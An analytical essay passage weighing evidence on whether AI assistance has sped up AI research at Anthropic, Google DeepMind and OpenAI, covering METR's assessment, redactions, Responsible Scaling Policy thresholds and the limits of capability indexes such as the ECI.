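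Some of the reasoning behind the estimate is public. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues sometimes didn't bother to test ideas that needed a day or two of coding, and that with AI they now test many more. Coding tools could plausibly lead to better models this way, because researchers test more ideas as well as writing code faster. But the company needs enough research compute to run the extra experiments, and the additional ideas may be worse.

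Other staff credited factors besides AI. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, by dprkay's count. One thought it was the biggest factor, and the other thought it was one of the two biggest. Another researcher's preferred explanation appears in the published text only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. This disagreement among people who work there every day is a reason to treat the 80% with caution, although METR could weigh their accounts against data that many of them may not have seen in one place.

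METR also judged that the models could not yet do major work on the central parts of training without people, though researchers had seen "signs of life" that this might soon change. The assessment is therefore mostly about AI helping people do research. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

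In informal Slack polls cited in the assessment, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average estimate in October was a speedup of about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. An emoji poll is even less rigorous, since colleagues can see one another's votes.

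The meaning of "12 times faster" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier and smaller claim, uses a strict definition. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author thought it very unlikely that the models were helping that much. A twelvefold gain by the same definition would be far more extraordinary. Most people who voted were probably thinking only of the tasks they use the model for, which gives a much higher number than counting the whole week.

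Cotra still finds it notable that the polls roughly match the labour uplift of about 10 that she derives from a doubling of progress. The match is only weak support for a doubling, because her figure could be wrong by a large factor and the employees were probably not estimating the quantity she models.

If AI assistance has such an effect at Anthropic, other companies with similar tools should show it too. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, therefore argues that OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research counts against METR's estimate. OpenAI's best model is not far behind Anthropic's, and its researchers' use of AI has risen sharply, yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is some evidence against a large effect from AI, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which may use its models differently or may have had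 better ones internally. A count of experiments also doesn't measure whether the experiments are getting better.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential details that might help rival developers speed up.

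METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can check much of the argument about pace. METR published the AECI chart with its unreleased models under labels such as "Model 4", and dprkay was able to redraw it with different models and lines. Anyone can compare it with the public ECI scores of released Claude models, as nostalgebraist did. But outsiders cannot rerun the tests on the unreleased models or confirm that growth in training compute did not speed up. The case for crediting AI with 80% is the hardest to check because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons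 for believing that AI is the main cause.

How much the hidden evidence should count is disputed. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. That is a fair reading of METR's statement that its overall judgement rests on more than benchmarks. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. The hidden evidence led most of a sceptical METR team, but not all of it, to judge that the pace had about doubled.

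Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though he said it was hard to state exactly how much. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were, he said, commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

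The argument has some merit, since a detailed account of which methods improved Claude fastest would be valuable to competitors. But withholding that account also leaves the company in control of which evidence about itself the public sees. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, points out that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and so has an interest in appearing to accelerate. It also has an incentive to understate any speed-up, because admitting to a dramatic one invites regulation and may trigger its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

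### The August risk report

Three months earlier, on 14 August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its latest risk report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI but did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic's figures on code per engineer have risen much faster than its estimates of research speed, but the company says in *When AI builds itself* that they almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

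METR read a private version of the same report, and Brinsa compares it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

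The public statement was accurate, but a reader would naturally take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a comfortable margin, and the private report gave no such margin. The example shows how much of what a lab knows can be left out of what it publishes, and in this case the omission made the acceleration look smaller.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report. Its May review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before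 automating it.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle models as they become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets this threshold under two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating that R&D rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

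In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's two main findings, that progress is about twice as fast and that AI is probably most of the reason. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The condition about causes is the easier one to satisfy because it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and METR's guess of 80% is well beyond that. Even someone who thinks hiring mattered more could accept that AI is a plausible cause.

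The condition about speed is much closer. METR's central judgement of "about twice" meets it, the main AECI estimate of 1.9 falls just short, and the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models falls well short. The policy also refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used an average over nineteen months. If Anthropic progressed unusually quickly for part of that time, the required rate is higher than METR's baseline suggests. But if coding agents were already helping in the summer of 2025, METR's baseline includes some of AI's contribution, and the true multiple is larger than 1.9.

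The policy concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR's figures cover well-specified tasks. If progress has been slower on work that calls for judgement, the overall pace would not have doubled even if the pace on benchmarks had.

The August report made yet another comparison, between Anthropic's research speed and what that speed would be without AI. On that measure, Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 for October is still below 2. Anthropic could therefore have been right in August that AI had not doubled its speed, and still have met a threshold that is based on the total pace of progress and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

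The error bars on the available measurements are too wide to distinguish a pace of 1.9 from a pace of 2, so "may imminently meet" and "has already crossed" are both defensible descriptions of the same data. Cotra's reading is more natural if the test is METR's best guess, since the policy does not require proof and covers what the company expects as well as what it has observed. Anthropic's reading needs a stricter standard of evidence than the wording Cotra describes, and Anthropic decides which standard applies.

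## The view that progress has kept a steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building models but that the lab's overall progress had not sped up. A few weeks later, METR published a very different conclusion about Anthropic. Epoch AI's data on public models seem to fit Google DeepMind's finding, because the best ECI score has followed a straight line since September 2024.

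People who hold this view can accept that progress sped up in 2024. They claim that the pace has stayed the same since, while the use of AI inside the labs has grown enormously. If AI were now a strong influence on progress, some broad measure of it should have started rising faster by now.

### DeepMind's capability index

Google DeepMind reports no significant "end-to-end" acceleration in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in a chapter on the risk of people losing control of AI. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of building a better model, so single steps may still have become faster.

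DeepMind measures the pace of progress with an in-house General Capability Index, its counterpart to the ECI and the AECI. The index reportedly combines results from 123 models on 92 benchmarks, and its trend rises in a straight line by about 0.1 points a month. This slope cannot be compared with the ECI's 14 points a year, because each index has its own arbitrary units. Epoch AI warns that the absolute slope of its index is meaningless, and that only a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. By that standard, DeepMind's straight line indicates a steady pace.

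Argon scored above the line. DeepMind credited this to more compute and greater organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt, which covered the report in October 2026. That is plausible, since Artificial Analysis noted that Argon was Google's first model of its size in seven months, and a lab that puts unusual resources into one large model should expect an unusually good score.

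But Argon is also the model most likely to show an effect from AI assistance, because Google built it while its engineers were rapidly handing over more of their coding. A single score above the line could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster pace. DeepMind can judge this better than outsiders because it knows how much compute it used. The next few models will be a better test, since they should keep pulling away from the old line if the pace has changed, and rise from Argon's level at the old rate if Argon was a one-time jump.

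### AI writes the code, but people still guide it

AI writes over 75% of DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which draws on the safety report. The share of code changes with around 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

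These numbers make a steady index less surprising. If an engineer has to explain the task, read the result and repeatedly ask for corrections, AI can write nearly every line without saving nearly all of the engineer's time.

AI's share of code-writing rose from 44% to 91% in five months, and DeepMind still found no significant acceleration. This is rough evidence against any claim that progress rises in step with the share of code AI writes. It is weaker evidence about AI assistance in general, because much of the work on models released by September was finished before the share reached its peak.

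OpenAI has described a similar gap between activity and progress. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected the overall pace to rise by less than these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. But it did not go as far as DeepMind, and described the findings as consistent with the impression of many of its staff that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

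*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, gives another reason to expect a modest effect. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from their benchmark scores. The predicted length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implied.

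Naam mainly argues against forecasts of AI doing years of work unaided, and the comparison is stronger evidence against those forecasts than against a present speed-up. A researcher who hands over thirty one-hour tasks a week may get a lot of help. But the gap suggests that benchmark scores overstate how much of a lab's work models can take over, which is consistent with the 88% of code changes that still need a person.

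### The straight line in public data

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly since the first reasoning models. It publishes the scores of the thirteen models behind that finding, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line fitted to those scores rises 14.2 points a year, and no model is much more than two points from it, which is within Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model.

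However, a trend that closely fits one line could still have sped up modestly. METR dates the change at Anthropic to around October 2025, so a natural check is to fit separate lines to the records before and after that date. Splitting the records at GPT-5 Pro, released that October, gives a rate of about 13 points a year before and 18 after, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Splitting them at GPT-5, released two months earlier, gives about 14 and 17, a speed-up of 1.2 times. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on GPT-5 Pro, which scored barely higher than GPT-5 and lies further below the overall line than any other record model.

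After June 2026, the best score fell behind the old trend, which would have taken it to about 164 by the start of August. It was still 162.5, because the strongest models released in July scored below Fable 5: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by just over a point and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by just under a point.

Epoch AI's scores are consistent with either no change or a speed-up of perhaps 1.2 to 1.4 times, but not with a doubling across the industry. If the best score had started rising 28 points a year in October 2025, it would have gained about 19 points by the time Anthropic released Fable 5, but it gained 12.

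This record is good evidence about the industry's best public models up to mid-2026, but weak evidence about any one company. Ten of the thirteen record models are OpenAI's, two are Google's and the last is Anthropic's, so a company that was behind could have doubled its pace for months without affecting the line. Epoch AI also cannot score companies' unreleased models. METR's figure of about two is for October 2026, after this record ends.

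### An effect too small to see

A trend can also look straight despite a real effect, as the earlier example of a 6% speed-up showed. Some forecasters used to think AI assistance was having an effect of about that size. Before METR's result, Ryan Greenblatt forecast a larger effect for 2026, with progress at 1.15 to 1.3 times the normal pace.

On the ECI, a 1.15x speed-up would raise the rate from 14 points a year to about 16, and a 1.3x speed-up to about 18. The best score would be one or two points above the old trend after six months, and two to four points above it after a year. Several models together give a better reading than one, so a speed-up at the top of Greenblatt's range might start to be detectable after a year, while one at the bottom would take much longer.

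These speed-ups would still mean a large change in how researchers work. On the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, progress 1.15 times as fast requires algorithmic efficiency to improve 1.3 times as fast and labour uplift to be about 1.7. At the top of the range, efficiency improves 1.6 times as fast and the uplift is about 2.6. So each researcher at a lab could be getting nearly twice as much done while the trend in the lab's capability index still looked straight.

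DeepMind's finding is therefore compatible with AI being very useful to its staff. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", which rules out a large change in pace, but a 10% or 15% change would probably have gone unnoticed.

The argument's weakness is that it can explain almost any steady trend. The trend would look the same whether AI assistance had no effect or gave a 10% boost, so it cannot support one of these over the other. The argument also stops working as the effect grows. At twice the old pace, the ECI would be 14 points above its trend within a year, too large a gap to attribute to noise. If AI assistance keeps improving and the indexes are still straight at the end of 2027, the better explanation will be that AI assistance has little influence on the pace.

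### Kavukcuoglu's account of Gemini 4

On 29 November 2026, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI systems were helping researchers to design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and fix faults. He did not claim that the process ran without people.

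News outlets have repeated the claim at different strengths. The Taiwanese article, 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), gives self-improvement as the main reason for the faster pace of development. The Spanish article, Qué!'s *Google lo admite* (2026), credits it with part of the gain in quality and also lists Google's own chips and its $205 billion of AI investment. Neither article gives a figure for how much DeepMind's development has sped up.

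The statement seems to contradict the lab's report from the month before. Timing may explain part of the difference. DeepMind wrote the report for Argon, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between late October and 18 November. AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, although a few weeks is a short time for a lab's pace to change much.

AI can contribute substantially to progress without accelerating it. Suppose that AI did a fifth of a lab's useful research this year, and that without it progress would have slowed by a fifth because good ideas had become harder to find. AI would then be a major factor in the year's gains, but the index would still be a straight line. A steady trend is proof that AI contributed nothing only if progress would have stayed steady without it.

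Google's incentives also differed between the two sources. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would raise questions about whether the lab's safeguards were adequate. An interview about a successful series of products is a chance to impress customers and investors, and crediting AI's help is more impressive than crediting the purchase of more chips. These incentives don't show that either claim is false. But the report is better evidence on the pace of progress because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview rests on the unquantified judgement of one very well-informed person.

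### Whether the labs simply differ

DeepMind and METR could both be right if Anthropic has sped up and Google has not. Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough comparison. The table shows each company's best public score at three dates around the change that METR reports, and the yearly rate of gain between those dates.

| Company | 31 Oct 2024 | 31 Oct 2025 | 31 July 2026 | Points a year to Oct 2025 | Points a year since |
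|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 134.3 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 13 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 136.6 | 150.3 | 161.7 | 14 | 15 |
| Google | 132.7 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 13 | 12 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved at about the same rate until October 2025. After that, Anthropic's rate rose by more than half, OpenAI's barely changed and Google's fell slightly. Public scores therefore give some support to both a speed-up at Anthropic and a steady pace at Google.

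Anthropic's figures depend heavily on the dates chosen. The company released a much better model in late October 2024, and if the first two dates are a month earlier, its rate rises only from 17 to 19 points a year. The order of the companies stays the same, with Anthropic fastest in the recent period and Google slowest. The table also ends before Google released Argon, and including it would raise Google's recent rate.

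A difference between labs could come partly from the quality of their tools. In July 2026 Google's best public model was eight points behind Anthropic's, a gap of nearly seven months at the industry's usual rate of progress. If Google's researchers relied mainly on Google's models, their assistants were about half a year behind those at Anthropic. When the usefulness of AI is growing quickly, that lag could be enough for one lab to show a visible speed-up while the other does not.

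The companies may also have handed over different amounts of work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is not comparable with DeepMind's figure of about 12% of code changes made without repeated human help, because DeepMind's figure covers only changes to code, while Anthropic's covers research work of every kind and depends on what Anthropic means by "leads".

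Google had problems too. SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, an industry analysis firm's comment on the management changes that put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, pointed to many departures from DeepMind's reinforcement-learning teams and to poor allocation of compute, for which Gemini had been competing with Google's cloud business. It put Google's chances of returning to the frontier at zero. Argon proved that wrong within weeks, but the diagnosis may still have been partly right. Losing experienced staff and chips would slow a lab down and could cancel out a gain from AI assistance. The diagnosis would also explain why more compute and organisational investment produced a score above the trend.

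If this explains the difference, DeepMind's steady index is a poor guide to what AI assistance can do at a lab with better tools and fewer troubles. If instead DeepMind and Anthropic measure progress differently, at least one of them has misjudged its own pace. Google's next models should help show which explanation is right, since its researchers now have Gemini 4 and the lab has more compute. A lasting rise in DeepMind's index during 2027 would suggest that Google got the same speed-up later.

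## Whether capability indexes can show a change of speed

DeepMind's straight trend line, Anthropic's steeper one and the 2024 bend in Epoch AI's all come from capability indexes. An index can rank models correctly and still measure speed poorly, just as a ruler with unevenly spaced marks can show which of two sticks is longer but not by how much. An index can show that progress has doubled in speed only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2024.

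### How an index is built

The ECI and the AECI use item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers developed to compare people who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses the same formula for the chance of a correct answer:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is ability and b is difficulty, both measured on the same scale, and a is the discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), makes P 50% when ability equals difficulty. If a is 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 2, those figures become 88% and 12%.

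*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. The method applies the formula to whole benchmarks because results for single questions are often unavailable. P becomes the model's score on the benchmark, and a and b describe the benchmark as a whole.

A model tested on two benchmarks can link models that have no test in common. Suppose model A was tested only on benchmark Y, model C only on benchmark Z, and model B on both, and that a is 1 for both benchmarks. On Y, A scores 73% and B scores 50%, so A is one unit more able than B. On Z, B scores 27%, so Z's difficulty is one unit above B's ability and therefore equal to A's. C scores 88% on Z, which puts C two units above A.

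Epoch AI estimates values for all the models and benchmarks together, choosing those that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

### Why the unit is a choice

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Ho and colleagues gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.7. Epoch AI's public index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

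Small differences in these settings change how many points a given gain is worth. Todd reports hearing that Anthropic gave 130 to the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 instead of the June original. If Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, the 20 points between the two models would cover a smaller gap in ability. Using Ho and colleagues' ability estimates, every gain would then look almost a quarter larger, and a rise of 14 points a year would become about 17. The ratio between two slopes on the same index would not change, so this would not affect METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast.

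The spacing between models is also a choice, and this one does affect ratios. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that ability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but a person who gets six maths questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. In the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines the spacing, and Epoch AI uses the logistic curve by convention.

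Suppose a lab releases four models six months apart, and they score 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% on one benchmark. One analyst converts the scores into ability with a straight line, and another uses the logistic curve. Both set their scales so that the 50% model gets 100 points and the 65% model gets 110.

| Month of release | Benchmark score | Ability, straight line | Ability, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
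| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 65% | 110 | 110 |
| 12 | 80% | 120 | 122 |
| 18 | 95% | 130 | 148 |

The analyst who fits a straight line reports steady progress of 20 points a year, while the analyst who fits a logistic curve finds that progress was about twice as fast in the last six months as in the six months before.

The disagreement over whether to use a straight line or a logistic curve is about how hard the questions are. If a model correctly answers every question below its ability and none above it, its score is the share of questions easier than its ability. Choosing a curve therefore means assuming how many questions there are at each level of difficulty. A straight line implies that they are spread evenly from easy to hard. A logistic curve implies that most are of medium difficulty and a few are very hard, so a model has to improve a great deal to get the last few right.

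This is why METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about difficulty. Often the data don't show which assumption is right. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and both fitted the ECI's data equally well, each explaining about 87% of the variation in scores.

An index with many benchmarks depends less on the choice of curve than the example suggests. Two models that both score above 90% on an easy test may score 40% and 60% on a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree. Lewis considers the choice a minor problem for the overall trend, since even replacing each model's ECI score with its rank gives a similar chart. But few harder tests exist for the best models, so the choice matters most for the newest scores, which are the evidence for any recent acceleration.

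Time horizons have the same problem, even though they are measured in minutes. Lewis points out that if the minutes are taken literally, the increase from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings. Ho and colleagues found that a steady rise on their index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, with each unit on their original scale multiplying the horizon by about 40. The same progress can therefore look steady or sharply accelerating, depending on the scale.

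The unit of ability is more meaningful in the Rasch model, the special case of the formula in which a is the same for every question. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains the model's special status in the theory of measurement. The ECI can't use the Rasch model because real benchmarks differ in discrimination. Even if it could, Lewis argues, the unit would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not rise in step with general ability.

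Usefulness may not rise in proportion to the index either. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra ECI point has recently added more to the speed of software research than earlier points did. If so, the ECI could rise at a steady rate while models' usefulness to researchers accelerated.

### When the tests change along with the models

Designers usually write benchmarks to separate the best models of the day, and Lewis argues that this could have produced some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as companies were releasing models that were good at those subjects. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, so a small difference in ability produces a larger difference in score. The fitting process can correct for this only if the same curve,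 shifted or stretched, fits every benchmark. Otherwise, some of the effect of the higher discrimination can appear as extra ability in the newer models.

Lewis finds a similar break in METR's original time-horizon tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single programming steps, while the rest are longer jobs that require many correct steps. If a job has ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once the best models had mastered the short tasks, and the trend did steepen at about that point.

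If Lewis is right, time horizons don't independently confirm the bend in the ECI, because both measures began using reasoning tests on reasoning models at about the same time. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation. But Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the data would look the same if benchmark discrimination had risen and the index had corrected for it properly. The new tests may have exaggerated the gain from reasoning models, but they can't account for all of it, because on the same METR tasks o1's time horizon was about four times that of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

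Chance can also produce a bend. Ho and colleagues simulated years of benchmark results and tried to detect a change of speed from the best scores. With realistic noise, their method detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a positive result should raise someone's confidence in a doubling from 50% to only about 72%. On real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just under the factor of 2 that they required for a detection.

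### Weak points in the tests

According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years, which is the main reason for combining benchmarks into an index. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why no single test lasts. A test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measures precisely, but only over a narrow range of ability. If its questions vary widely in difficulty, the test covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

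Saturation usually hides acceleration. A model that scores 96% has only four points left to gain, and some of those may be unreachable because the benchmark's answers contain mistakes. Harder benchmarks solve this, but their difficulty is harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models had done well on them. Estimates are therefore least reliable at the top of the scale, where a recent change of speed would appear.

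For time horizons, the limit is the length of the longest task. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd used its score on Anthropic's index to estimate its time horizon at around 40 hours, but METR's longest task was 30 hours. Beyond 30 hours, the figure depends on how an analyst extends the curve. Todd suggested watching the 80% horizon instead, which should have been about six hours for Mythos, within the range of the tasks.

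METR's November update added tasks that should take people far longer, though Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. If the hardest tasks really took half as long as estimated, the best models' time horizons would look twice as long as they are. At one doubling every four months, that error would equal four months of progress.

Companies also train models with benchmarks in mind, which could raise scores without improving ability. To test for this, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which a major lab had published results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates from the published benchmarks were higher by about a sixth of a year's progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences nearly that large, so the gap is not good evidence of gaming. The test doesn't rule gaming out either, because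 a lab can train for a benchmark without publishing its score. But inflated scores would look like acceleration only if the inflation grew over time, since a constant amount would leave the slope unchanged.

The choice of which subjects to test is a bigger problem. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives four scores instead of one. It finds that the best models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and are reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic work (tasks carried out over many steps). On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed the average person but not human experts. A single score averages these abilities, so how fast it rises depends on the weight given to each.

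The mix of subjects also affects comparisons between companies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An index will therefore favour Anthropic if it includes more coding and Google if it includes more images.

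### Mythos as a jump or a new slope

Anthropic's capability index rose about as much in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview as it normally would in six. Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting one line to the models before a chosen release and another to those after it. With Opus 4.5 as the chosen release, progress was 1.86 times as fast afterwards. With Opus 4.6, the next model, it was 4.28 times as fast, because the second line then depended almost entirely on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

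Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was the most plausible explanation. He also considered two explanations that would imply lasting acceleration. Models might have been learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that would make ever longer tasks easier. Or AI assistance might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

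AI assistance is unlikely to have caused most of the jump. The estimated productivity gains were too small. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6, the best model available before Mythos, about doubled their output. Ryan Greenblatt thought that even with Mythos, output was nearer 1.6 times what it would be without AI. Todd converts this into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance, although it kept the details private.

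Claude Opus 4.7's score supports the idea that Mythos Preview's jump came from a larger training run. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored about 1 point above the company's earlier trend, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months' progress. A larger training run would have improved only Mythos Preview, whereas better methods should have given Opus 4.7 some of the gain too, unless Anthropic had mostly finished it before those methods were ready.

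Later models provide a better test. Suppose the old trend was 14 points a year and Anthropic finishes another model of Mythos's size six months later. It should score about 7 points more than Mythos Preview if the old rate has resumed, and about 14 more if the rate has doubled. The difference between those two predictions is larger than the margin of error of about three points on a single model, so a few such models could confirm or rule out a doubling. If the rate had risen only 1.3 times, the new model would gain about 9 points, which would be hard to tell from 7.

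The unreleased models in METR's data come closest to this test, and they do not fit a jump followed by a return to the old pace. But the chart has fewer independent results than points. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. He takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, which would make them weak evidence about the pace between generations. He also assumes that "Model 4", a high scorer, is another model of the Mythos class. If so, it is one of the few available checks on what happened after the jump.

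The best explanation is that Mythos was a jump, probably from a larger training run, and that Anthropic has also progressed faster since then. dprkay estimates that the later slope is about 1.6 times the earlier one. That figure is a better guide to the lasting change than 1.9, but it depends on very few models.

### Why public and internal models can disagree

Todd reported that Mythos was well above trend on Anthropic's index but roughly on trend on Epoch AI's, and guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks. A commenter on his review pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data. The chart on Epoch AI's scale showed Anthropic's scores, converted so that other companies' models could appear beside Claude.

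The difference came mostly from which trend Mythos was compared with. Mythos scored about 161 on the converted scale, far above Anthropic's earlier trend. But OpenAI's models had been ahead of Anthropic's, and the trend for the best model from any company had already reached about 160, so Mythos was only slightly above it.

Internal records also include models that the public never sees, or sees months later. A public index has to use release dates, so if a company starts holding its best models back for longer, its progress will look slower in the index than it is.

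The two indexes also differ in content. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these to Epoch AI's public data, so the same score isn't equivalent on both indexes. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic's mix of benchmarks shifted towards its models' strengths, as Lewis suspects happened with public benchmarks in 2024.

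Epoch AI's straight line follows the best public model from any company, while METR's doubling applies to one company's models, including unreleased ones, so the two findings about the recent pace don't contradict each other.

Even a perfect index couldn't show what caused the change at Anthropic. The delayed gain from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects would produce the same rise in Anthropic's scores from late 2025 as AI assistance would.

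## Whether faster model releases are evidence of faster development

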